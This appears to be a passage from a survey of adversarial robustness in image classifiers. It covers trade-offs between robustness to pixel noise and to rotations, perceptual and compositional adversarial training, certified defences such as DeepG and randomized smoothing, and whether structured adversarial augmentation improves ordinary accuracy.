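If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η is 0.02. The sign of the strong feature then matches the label 97.7% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches it only 50.8% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all the weak features also matches it 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore be equally accurate using the strong feature alone or the weak features alone.

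The noise attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04. For an input with label +1, lowering each weak feature by 0.04 moves its mean from 0.02 to −0.02, so the weak features look exactly as they do for the label −1. The classifier that adds up the weak features is then right only 2.3% of the time. The classifier that uses the strong feature is barely affected, because that feature's mean falls from 1 to 0.96 at most.

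The rotation attacker moves features around the grid without changing their values. Swapping weak features has almost no effect because they all follow the same distribution, so the attack depends on moving the strong feature. With shifts of up to three places in each direction, the strong feature can land in any of N = 49 positions. The attacker can almost always find a move that puts a weak feature with the wrong sign in the strong feature's usual position, which misleads a classifier that reads that position. The classifier that uses only weak features can ignore all 49 positions and stay about as accurate as before.

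So each of these simple classifiers resists one attack and fails under the other. A cleverer one might try to search the 49 positions for the strong feature. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this can't help much, in three steps:

1. Start with an input labelled +1 and let the noise attacker flip the weak features. The result has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1.
2. Start with an input labelled −1, where everything points to −1, and move the strong feature to a random one of the N positions. A single unusual number among many noisy ones is hard to detect, so the result looks nearly the same as an input made only of weak features. The same argument also works backwards, so a second move can produce something that looks nearly the same as an input whose strong feature points to +1.
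3. Both attackers have now produced almost the same distribution of inputs, but the correct label is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Whatever the classifier answers, being right more often in one case means being wrong more often in the other.

The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to little more than 100%. Formally, its average error is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

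where the last term is an allowance that shrinks as the strong feature gets more places to hide. A classifier that always answers +1 already achieves an average error of 1/2. For N = 49, 1/√N is about 0.14, so the theorem may leave some room at realistic sizes.

The result depends on how easily the strong feature is lost. In a photograph, a shifted dog keeps its outline and fur, and a network can recognise it in the new place. Tramèr and Boneh accept that their data are far simpler than real images, and suggest only that networks may rely on superficial statistics that behave similarly.

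### How large the conflict is for real networks

Tramèr and Boneh then trained CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks against either ℓ∞ noise (4/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST) or the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, the method of Engstrom and colleagues. They tested on 1,000 images from each dataset, using a grid search to choose the rotations and shifts. The table shows accuracy under attack, rounded to whole percentages and counting images misclassified before the attack as errors.

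| Training | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, rotation and shift | MNIST, noise | MNIST, rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise | 71% | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Rotation and shift | 0% | 83% | 0% | 95% |

Robustness did not carry over in either direction, but a single network could learn to resist both attacks. When Tramèr and Boneh trained on whichever attack gave the higher loss for each picture, accuracy was 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on MNIST against an attacker who could choose the more damaging of the two. If resisting one attack had not made it harder to resist the other, accuracy could have reached at most 71.0% and 91.4%. This trade-off lowered accuracy by between five and eight percentage points, far less than in the toy model, where no classifier does much better than guessing.

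The jointly trained network's lower robustness may be avoidable. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotated CIFAR-10 pictures have black corners. A program could check for these corners and send pictures that have them to the rotation-trained network and the rest to the noise-trained network. Averaged over the two attacks, it would do as well as the two specialised networks. The jointly trained network didn't learn this solution, which suggests that the training method is part of the problem. It also reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures under attack, so it may have memorised them instead of learning features that withstand both changes.

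An attacker can also mix the two changes. Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's budget between rotation and noise, for instance allowing a rotation of up to 15 degrees with half the usual noise. This lowered the jointly trained networks' accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise in the same way lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0% on CIFAR-10. The toy model predicts this difference for simple linear classifiers. Splitting the budget between two kinds of noise gains the attacker nothing, because both act through the same weights. A small move, however, is enough to hide the strong feature, which leaves most of the noise budget for the weak ones.

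In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues studied the conflict using random rotations and shifts rather than worst-case ones. The larger the noise they trained networks on, the less accurate the networks were on rotated and shifted pictures. This agrees with the MNIST result of Engstrom and colleagues, where noise training made rotations and shifts more damaging.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simple statistical setting. Their proof uses a cyclic code, a set of strings in which moving any string's last entry to the front gives a string that is also in the set. This makes shifts easy to describe mathematically. The noise attacker needs to change each of an input's d values by at most 4/√d, which shrinks as d grows. As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues propose a curriculum that starts training with mild noise and small transformations and gradually strengthens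 both.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, there is no trade-off between resistance to rotation and accuracy on unaltered pictures, and reports supporting experiments. Its method penalises a network for responding differently to a picture and its transformed copy. The method did about as well as specialised designs, or better.

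Those designs show that protection can fail to carry over even between two geometric changes. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested networks built so that their internal features turn along with the picture. On CIFAR-10, such a network made fewer errors on unaltered images than a standard ResNet (6.1% against 8.9%) and resisted rotations and shifts far better. It was only marginally better against the flow-field warps of stAdv, evidently because being built to handle rotation of the whole picture helps little against small movements that differ from pixel to pixel.

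### Training on everything that looks similar

If defences against one family of changes keep failing against others, one response is to train on a set that contains most of the families. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) aimed to cover every change that a person wouldn't notice. No formula defines that set, so they approximated it with the LPIPS score.

To compute it, they pass a picture through a network and record the activations at each layer. They rescale them so that every position in a layer has length 1, divide by the square root of the number of positions, and join everything into one long list, φ(x). The distance between two pictures is

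d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

and the attacker may use any x′ within a distance ε of the original. The network that measures the distance can be the one under attack or a separate one.

Ordinary PGD doesn't fit this set, because the best step is no longer the gradient or its sign. Let A be the table of rates at which the activations in φ change with each pixel value. For a small pixel change v, the distance is about ‖Av‖, and the step that raises the loss fastest for a given distance is proportional to

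(AᵀA)⁻¹g

where g is the loss gradient. This is the penalty formula R⁻¹g again, with a price that depends on how strongly the network's features react to each change. Laidlaw and colleagues call the attack Perceptual PGD. The matrix is too large to invert, so they solve for the step approximately, and then pull the picture back if it has gone too far.

Their stronger attack avoids the inverse. It maximises

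loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

so the attacker moves freely within the allowed distance and pays for anything beyond it. The loss here is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The attack adjusts the price λ as it runs until it finds a picture that both fools the network and stays within the limit. This is the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, or LPA.

Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of LPA to search, for each picture in a training batch, for the altered picture within the distance limit that has the highest loss. It then adjusts the network to lower that loss. Mądry and colleagues use the same procedure for noise, with a different set of allowed changes.

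Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting network on ImageNet-100 with five attacks: ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, changes to JPEG coefficients, stAdv's warps and ReColorAdv's colour changes. They counted a picture as correctly classified only if the network withstood all five.

| Training | Accuracy under the worst of five attacks |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 noise | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 32.5% |

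The perceptually trained network had seen none of the five attacks in training, so its results are evidence that protection can carry over. It probably carries over because the perceptual set nearly contains the others. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the test pictures on which each attack succeeded. LPA succeeded on nearly all those that were vulnerable to ℓ2 noise or warps, and on others that withstood both.

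The protection is still far from complete. The network misclassified about two thirds of the pictures under the worst of the five attacks, and LPA itself reduced the accuracy of the most robust network in the study to 2.4%.

The approach also depends on how well LPIPS matches human perception. In an Amazon Mechanical Turk study, Laidlaw and colleagues found that it agreed well with people's judgements for seven kinds of attack at several strengths. Fazlija and colleagues later found it a poor guide to how natural the images from unrestricted attacks looked. Both findings could hold if LPIPS works for faint changes and fails for conspicuous ones, but then training on a small LPIPS distance would prepare a network only for faint changes.

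### Six changes in a learned order

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, took the opposite approach and listed the changes they wanted to cover. Their attack combines six: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and ℓ∞ noise. They call the first five, which have one parameter each, semantic changes.

The attacker chooses each parameter by a one-number version of PGD. If δ is the parameter, such as the angle of rotation, each step is

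δ ← clip(δ + s · sign(∂L/∂δ))

where s is the step size and clipping keeps δ within its limits. Because only the sign of the derivative counts, each parameter moves by a fixed amount per step, so the attacker can choose a sensible step for degrees and another for brightness.

The attacker applies the changes one after another, and their order matters. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2, the brightness change adds 0.2 and the contrast change multiplies by 1.5. Brightness first gives 0.6, and contrast first gives 0.5. Six changes can come in 720 orders, too many to try for every picture, so Hsiung and colleagues turn the choice into a problem that gradients can solve:

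1. Set up a square table with a row for each stage of the attack and a column for each kind of change. Each entry is the weight given to that change at that stage, and every row and column adds up to 1.
2. Make a blended picture. At each stage, apply all the changes separately to the current picture and average the results using that stage's weights.
3. Compute how the loss on the blended picture changes with each weight, and raise the weights that increase it. Then rescale the rows and columns in turn until they add up to 1 again.
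4. Convert the table into an actual order, with one change for each stage.

The attack uses the blended picture only to find the order, and applies the real changes in sequence. The learned order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet compared with a random order.

Hsiung and colleagues' method, generalized adversarial training, starts from a network that already resists ℓ∞ noise and continues training it on images altered by the composite attack. Training from scratch was unstable. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy over all test images when the attack applies its changes in the learned order.

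| Test set and training | No attack | Five semantic changes | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual | 82.4% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, composite | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, noise | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, composite | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

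Noise training made the networks less robust to semantic changes. Noise-trained networks make more errors to begin with, but that explains only part of the difference. On ImageNet, the ordinary network kept 27% of its original accuracy under the five semantic changes, while the noise-trained one kept 14%. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 46% and the noise-trained one kept 24%.

Perceptual training did no better than noise training here, although it had done well against the warps and recolourings in its own tests. People would easily notice a large change of hue, unlike ReColorAdv's small shifts.

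Compared with noise training, Hsiung and colleagues improved accuracy under the semantic attack by 45 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 30 on ImageNet. Under an attack on hue alone on ImageNet, however, the composite-trained network kept 51.0% accuracy, about the same as the ordinary network's 50.9%. The attack reduced the composite-trained network's accuracy by fewer points, but that network was already 16 points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

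These tests use the same six changes as the training, so they don't show whether the protection extends to other changes, such as smooth warps. The accuracies may also be too high, because a better attack could lower them and only a proof could rule one out. This attack chooses the angle of rotation in ten gradient steps, and Engstrom and colleagues found gradient search much weaker than grid search for rotations.

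Hsiung and colleagues also compared the ten best CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public ranking by resistance to ℓ∞ noise. The ranking under AutoAttack had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.38 with the rankings under their composite attack. They take this as a sign that noise tests give an incomplete picture of robustness. They are probably right, but this comparison is weak evidence. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.38 could easily arise by chance, and the composite attack's two rankings, one using a random order and the other a learned order, had a correlation of only 0.16 with each other.

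### Hue rotation in 2026

A more recent test also found that noise training makes networks more sensitive to colour. In *The Shape of Events* (September 2026), Kihara, Yasuki and Taki compared nine versions of ResNet-34 on ImageNet pictures after rotating all the hues by the same angle, from 0 to 324 degrees in steps of 36. They did not search for the worst angle, so the results describe typical behaviour under a colour change.

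Of the nine networks, one had ordinary training, one was trained on PGD noise of up to 8/255, and one on random noise. A fourth was trained partly on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images keep their shapes but have the textures of paintings. The other five were trained partly or wholly to match the outputs of a teacher network. Two of these five had a teacher trained on data from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so captures mostly edges. The table covers six of the nine networks.

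| Training | Unaltered | Average over ten hue angles | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| PGD noise | 66.0% | 50.6% | 49.5% |
| Random noise | 74.4% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary and stylised pictures | 72.2% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Correct labels and event teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Event teacher only | 53.5% | 52.4% | 52.6% |

The network trained on PGD noise lost the most accuracy of the nine networks. Its average accuracy over the ten angles was 15.4 points below its accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 12.1 for the ordinary network. The two networks with an event teacher lost 4.3 and 1.1 points, though both were less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary network.

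Kihara and colleagues say that noise training with PGD didn't help because it prepares a network for small, fine-grained changes to separate pixels, whereas a hue rotation changes the whole picture in a coordinated way. They suggest that it did harm because the network learns to rely less on fine texture, which noise can easily disturb, and more on what remains, including colour.

The greyscale results fit this explanation. If the network trained on worst-case noise depends more on colour, removing colour should hurt it more, and it lost 16.5 points compared with 11.5 for the ordinary network. Training on random noise had no such effect, so the harm seems to come from the search for worst-case noise rather than from noise itself.

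But the training recipes also differed in their use of RandAugment, a set of random alterations that includes colour changes. Kihara and colleagues used it for the ordinary and random-noise networks but left it out of the PGD training so that it wouldn't interfere with the noise. The PGD network's extra sensitivity to hue may therefore come partly from seeing less varied colours in training. That network also trained for 50 passes through the data, while the others had 120.

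## Can robustness to every transformation in a family be proved?

A failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. A certificate does, for one image, by proving that no transformation in a stated family and range changes the classifier's label. When the family has few parameters, a proof can cover all of it, which helps the defender. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack within that family and range.

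### The angles between the grid points

If a family of transformations is finite, testing every member can prove robustness. For example, shifting a picture by up to three whole pixels each way produces only 49 versions. But a rotation angle can take infinitely many values, so they can't all be tested. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that someone could test a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees and still miss one that fools the network, such as one between 30 and 30.00009 degrees.

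A limit on how fast the network's output changes would close the gap. Let m(θ) be the correct class's score minus the highest other score at angle θ, and suppose it changes by at most L per degree. If two tested angles are h degrees apart and have margins m₁ and m₂, then at every angle between them

m(θ) ≥ (m₁ + m₂ − Lh)/2

This is the level at which the steepest possible falls from the two sides meet. The label cannot change between the two angles if m₁ + m₂ is greater than Lh. With a margin of 2 at every grid angle and L = 10, a spacing of 0.3 degrees is enough, so 201 tests would cover every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

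L is called a Lipschitz constant, and finding a useful one for a deep network is the hard part. Multiplying the limits for each layer usually gives a value that is far too large, because it assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can.

### Enclosing each pixel between two lines

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply the neighbour argument to pixels instead of the network's output. As a picture turns, each pixel takes its value from a different place in the original, so its value follows a curve. Their program, DeepG, encloses that curve between two straight lines. It finds the lower line in three steps:

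1. Sample some angles, and fit the line that lies as close as possible below the sampled values.
2. Use a Lipschitz constant for the pixel to limit how far the curve could dip below the line between samples.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

In one MNIST example, a pixel had values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles φ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best line below these points was 1.07 − 0.9φ. The pixel's value could fall at most 0.10 below that line, so 0.97 − 0.9φ is a valid lower bound for every angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

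A verifier then propagates the lines through the network layer by layer, bounding each nonlinear step above and below with new lines. If the resulting bounds prove that the correct class's score stays above all the others, no angle in the range changes the label.

An earlier method recorded only the lowest and highest value of each pixel. This ignores that all the pixels depend on the same angle, so the verifier must also allow for images in which one pixel has turned by 0 degrees and its neighbour by 45. For shifts of up to two pixels each way on MNIST, the earlier method certified none of the correctly classified images, while DeepG certified 77.0%. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, the earlier method certified 28.4% of them and DeepG 87.8%. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.2%, so DeepG certified about 62.5% of all test images.

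A failed proof doesn't show that a network is vulnerable. In one MNIST test, Balunović and colleagues combined rotations of up to 5 degrees with small changes of scale, contrast and brightness. A hundred random transformations of each image caused no errors, but DeepG certified only 34.0% of the images. The network may be robust on the other 66%, or it may misclassify some of them under transformations that the random attack missed.

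A network's training affects how much a verifier can prove about it. For two-pixel shifts on MNIST, DeepG certified 12.0% of images with ordinary training, 46.5% with randomly shifted training images, and 77.0% when training also included PGD noise. Balunović and colleagues explain that the slack in the bounds acts like pixel noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify.

### Writing a colour change as a layer

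Mohapatra and colleagues' method, Semantify-NN, puts the transformation inside the network. Hue is well suited to this. On a colour wheel numbered from 0 to 6, the red strength of a fully saturated colour of medium lightness is

1 − r(h − 1) + r(h − 2) + r(h − 4) − r(h − 5)

where h is the hue, and r(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks already use r, under the name ReLU, as their nonlinear step. The recolouring therefore becomes an extra layer at the front, and a standard verifier can treat the size of the hue shift as the network's only input.

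For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Semantify-NN certified robustness to hue shifts of up to 108 degrees around the colour wheel on average, and a grid attack first succeeded at an average of 118 degrees. The same kind of verifier certified only 0.4 degrees when the hue shift was converted into a single noise budget for the pixel values. These averages somewhat overstate the network's robustness, because each test considered one randomly chosen wrong label instead of all nine.

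Mohapatra and colleagues found rotation much harder. Each pixel of the original affects a given pixel of the rotated image only within a narrow range of angles, and straight lines bound this effect poorly. A single pass of the verifier also covers every average of the images in its range, and an average of images at very different angles can look like another class. The team therefore divided the range into half-degree pieces and each piece into 100 smaller ones. This raised the average certified angle for the same CIFAR-10 network from 0.008 to 10.65 degrees, still well below the 30.81 degrees at which the grid attack succeeded.

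### Faster proofs and moving cameras

DeepG is slow because it refines its bounds repeatedly. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced this refinement with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The best line below a set of samples must touch at least one of them, so their program, Super-DeepG, finds the best line through each sample and keeps the closest fit. It then divides the range into equal parts and computes the correction for all of them together. Each row of the table gives results on 100 test images.

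| Transformation | Accuracy, no transformation | Certified accuracy | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 210.7 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 460.9 s | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.7 s | 7.58 s |

DeepG certified the same share of images in all three rows. Some of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

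Super-DeepG also certified 18% of images from TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes, for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with no special training for rotation. This is progress, because DeepG is too slow for this dataset, but the range of rotations is narrow and the images are still small.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended pixel bounds to changes of perspective. When a camera moves in front of a flat surface, such as a runway or a traffic sign, the picture changes by a homography, which keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge. The new coordinates are fractions, so the proof has to account for possible jumps in a pixel's value where a denominator reaches zero. The researchers describe this as the first formal verification of such changes, and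 they found systematic weaknesses to camera motion in networks from a verification competition. The method requires a mostly flat scene with nothing passing in front of it, unless the camera only turns on the spot.

### Smoothing over the angle

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier whose output can't change quickly as the picture changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture and return the label that the original network gives most often. They certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes of ℓ2 length below 0.5. That limit is far too small to cover rotation, since tilting the plain horizon by two degrees produced a change of length about 29.

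Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, randomise the transformation instead. For rotation, their classifier takes a vote over randomly turned copies, as in the defence of Engstrom and colleagues, but draws the angles from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be a lower limit on the probability of that label and q an upper limit on the probability of any other. If rotations combine exactly, the label is the same after any rotation smaller than

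(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left.

Suppose σ is 30 degrees and the network outputs "dog" for 920 of 1,000 random rotations. With 99% confidence, the true probability of "dog" is at least about 0.9, so every other label has a probability of at most 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Multiplying their difference, 2.56, by half of σ, 15 degrees, gives a guaranteed range of about 38 degrees either way.

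The proof uses the worst network consistent with these numbers. That network answers "dog" at every angle below 38 degrees, which covers 90% of the bell curve, and fails at every angle above. An attacker who turns the picture by γ degrees moves the centre of the bell curve to γ. As long as γ is below 38, more than half of the random angles still fall on the "dog" side. The proof does not depend on the network's interior, so it works for networks of any size.

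### Why interpolation breaks the proof

The attacker rotates the picture, and the classifier then rotates it again. The argument relies on the result being the same as the original picture rotated once by the sum of the angles. The two differ on a pixel grid, because each rotation fills a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

If a row of five pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 is shifted half a pixel to the right, averaging neighbouring pixels gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single whole-pixel shift would have given 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Similarly, rotating a photograph twice by 15 degrees blurs it more than rotating it once by 30 degrees, and the difference may change a network's output.

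Fischer and colleagues estimate how large this difference can get, then use pixel noise as a second layer of smoothing so that the difference doesn't change the classifier's prediction. They certified 90% accuracy on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 30 degrees. On ImageNet they certified 16%, but only against randomly chosen rotations, because finding the largest error over all the attacker's angles would have taken too long.

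### How TSS returns to the grid

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) separates transformations that combine exactly, meaning that two in a row equal a single one of the same kind, from those that don't. Two blurs equal one stronger blur, and two brightness changes equal a single brightness change. Whole-pixel shifts also combine exactly if mirrored content fills the gaps. Smoothing over the parameters works directly for these transformations.

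For rotation and scaling, TSS smooths with pixel noise alone and combines this with a grid:

1. Turn the picture to each angle on a grid, and check that the smoothed classifier gives the correct label. Let R be the smallest ℓ2 change that any of these pictures provably tolerates.
2. Prove that every rotation between the grid angles lies within an ℓ2 distance M of a picture on the grid.
3. If M is less than R, the label is correct over the whole range.

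The attacker turns the picture only once, so the proof doesn't need two rotations to combine. TSS accounts for interpolation's effect on M by comparing pictures at many more closely spaced angles and using a Lipschitz constant for the squared distance to cover the gaps between them. These comparisons don't involve the network. In one CIFAR-10 set-up, TSS ran the classifier at 556 angles and compared pictures at 200 points in each interval.

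The grid of angles has to be fine. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. In the 299-pixel picture of the sea, tilting the level horizon by 0.024 degrees produces a change of that length, so neighbouring angles could be at most about 0.05 degrees apart. Covering 30 degrees in either direction would take more than 1,200 angles, each with its own set of noisy copies.

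The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images per dataset, with the range in brackets. Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 98.2% (±50%) | 87.0% (±40%) | 70.0% (±40%) |
| Brightness and contrast | 97.6% (±50% each) | 82.4% (±40% each) | 61.4% (±40% each) |
| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |
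| Scaling | 97.2% (±30%) | 58.8% (±30%) | 26.4% (±30%) |
| Rotation, brightness and ℓ2 noise of 0.05 | 96.6% (±50°, ±20%) | 55.2% (±30°, ±20%) | 26.6% (±30°, ±20%) |

For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, TSS certified 70.6% of test images, compared with Super-DeepG's 65%. The two results used different networks and test images, and Super-DeepG's proofs have no statistical uncertainty. Smoothing also requires more computation for every prediction, because the classifier has to process many randomly transformed copies of the image.

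The network smoothed to guarantee robustness to rotation on ImageNet classified only 46.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, its certified accuracy was 30.4%. More noise raised the tolerance R but made the pictures harder to recognise. Certified accuracy fell to 20.0% when the standard deviation was doubled to 1.0, and to 9.8% when it was halved to 0.25. Under the strongest rotation attack that Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed network kept 37.8% accuracy, barely more than the ordinary network's 37.0%. For brightness, smoothing lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures only to 72.2% and raised accuracy under attack from 18.4% to 70.4%.

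### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees covers neither a turn of 31 degrees nor a slight shift. It also applies only to one exact mathematical version of the change. TSS blackens everything outside a central circle before classifying a rotated picture, and its brightness changes ignore clipping, the rule that a pixel can't become brighter than white. Semantify-NN includes clipping as two extra ReLU steps.

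Most certificates also assume an unaltered starting picture, but a system in use may receive one that someone has already rotated. Proving that the label won't change if the received picture is rotated another 30 degrees isn't enough, because rotating it back doesn't restore the original exactly. Fischer and colleagues address this case by bounding every original that could have produced the received picture, but their method requires a lot of computation.

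*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex transformations that don't combine in a simple way. Flow fields are harder because they have so many parameters. A warp of a CIFAR-10 picture has 2,048, and even splitting the range of each in two would produce 2²⁰⁴⁸ pieces to check. A verifier can instead bound each pixel separately, but then it ignores the link between neighbouring displacements and has to certify robustness to something close to independent noise on every pixel. At strong edges, even a displacement of 0.3 pixels can change a pixel's value by several times the usual noise budget.

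Smoothing over the displacements wouldn't avoid the problem even if warps combined exactly. Moving each of the 1,024 pixels by 0.3 pixels is a parameter change of length 9.6. With p = 0.9, covering that length requires displacing every pixel independently at random, with a standard deviation of 7.5 pixels in each direction, which would scramble a picture only 32 pixels wide.

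## Does training on structured adversarial examples improve ordinary accuracy?

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Training on structured adversarial images has raised it in some experiments and lowered it in others. Luo and colleagues designed their recolourings and warps to raise it, but their gains over the best existing methods were tiny. A cruder method, which tries ten random rotations and shifts of each picture and trains the network on the hardest one along with the original, has produced clearer gains.

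### The case for a structured step

Luo and colleagues expected structured steps to be better training material than raw adversarial noise or random augmentation. Raw noise may waste a network's capacity on unnatural changes, and random augmentation can't cover families with many parameters. A warp of a CIFAR-10 picture, for example, has 2,048 parameters, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√2,048, or 0.02, with the most damaging one. A short random warp therefore typically changes the loss by about 2% as much as the most damaging warp of the same length, and half the time it lowers the loss.

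Luo and colleagues hope that a network trained on the most difficult changes will also handle easier ones. This assumes that hard pictures are useful for training, but a picture can be hard to classify because the change has damaged the object, as with the flattened rugby ball. Training on such a picture teaches the network to attach a label to something nobody would recognise.

### Training from scratch

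Luo and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with many more features per layer, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and STL-10 has ten classes but only 5,000 labelled training images. They trained for 200 passes through the data.

The basic augmentation flipped half the pictures, cropped them at random and blanked out a 16 × 16 pixel square. The researchers compared this with AutoAugment, which follows a policy found by an earlier automated search, and RandAugment, which picks operations at random. They also tested adding a structured change to half the pictures before any other augmentation. They used a tenth of the training images to choose the settings, and averaged each result over ten runs.

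| Other augmentation | Structured change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 95.56% | 77.41% | 84.60% |
| Basic | Warp | 95.79% | 76.82% | 85.41% |
| Basic | Recolouring | 95.80% | 77.45% | 86.11% |
| AutoAugment | None | 95.70% | 77.41% | 84.46% |
| AutoAugment | Warp | 95.77% | 77.26% | 85.39% |
| AutoAugment | Recolouring | 95.86% | 76.97% | 85.21% |
| RandAugment | None | 94.95% | 74.56% | 88.75% |
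| RandAugment | Warp | 93.22% | 70.14% | 87.96% |
| RandAugment | Recolouring | 94.78% | 74.18% | 88.84% |

The best result on each dataset used recolouring, combined with something different each time. These results beat the best ones without a structured change by 0.16 points on CIFAR-10, 0.04 on CIFAR-100 and 0.09 on STL-10.

Recolouring helped most when Luo and colleagues added it to the basic augmentation on STL-10, raising accuracy from 84.60% to 86.11% and removing about a tenth of the errors. But RandAugment reached 88.75% on STL-10 without computing any gradients. Adding warps to RandAugment on CIFAR-100 gave the worst result, lowering accuracy from 74.56% to 70.14%. RandAugment alone had already lowered accuracy by almost three points, so the two together may have distorted the pictures too much.

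Adding a structured change raised accuracy in 10 of the 18 cases in the table and lowered it in the other eight. Five of the eight decreases were on CIFAR-100.

### Are the gains larger than chance?

Luo and colleagues don't report how much their ten runs varied. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy of 95.8% has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, which is more than the 0.16-point gain. The sampling error is about 0.4 points for CIFAR-100 and for STL-10, which has 8,000 test images. But these figures overstate the uncertainty in comparing the two methods, because both are tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same difficult ones.

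Accuracy also varies with the random choices made during training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. With that standard deviation, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.07 points.

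If Luo's network varied by a similar amount, the CIFAR-10 gain is about 2.4 standard errors. This is some evidence of a real improvement, though slightly weaker because the gain is the best of six structured combinations. The gains of 0.04 and 0.09 points could easily be chance. Jordan found that networks make roughly independent errors from run to run, which implies more variation on datasets with more images that networks are unsure about, such as STL-10 and CIFAR-100. The 1.51-point gain from recolouring on STL-10 and the 4.42-point loss from warping on CIFAR-100 are too large for this variation to explain.

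### Fine-tuning a trained network

Luo and colleagues also started from EfficientNet-B0, a small pretrained network, and continued training it for 350 passes through each dataset. Here they used one kind of augmentation at a time and applied the structured changes to every image.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Warp | Recolouring | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.60% | 97.34% | 97.44% | 96.39% |
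| CIFAR-100 | 85.68% | 85.87% | 85.25% | 84.09% | 80.38% |
| STL-10 | 97.55% | 97.61% | 97.61% | 97.32% | 97.14% |

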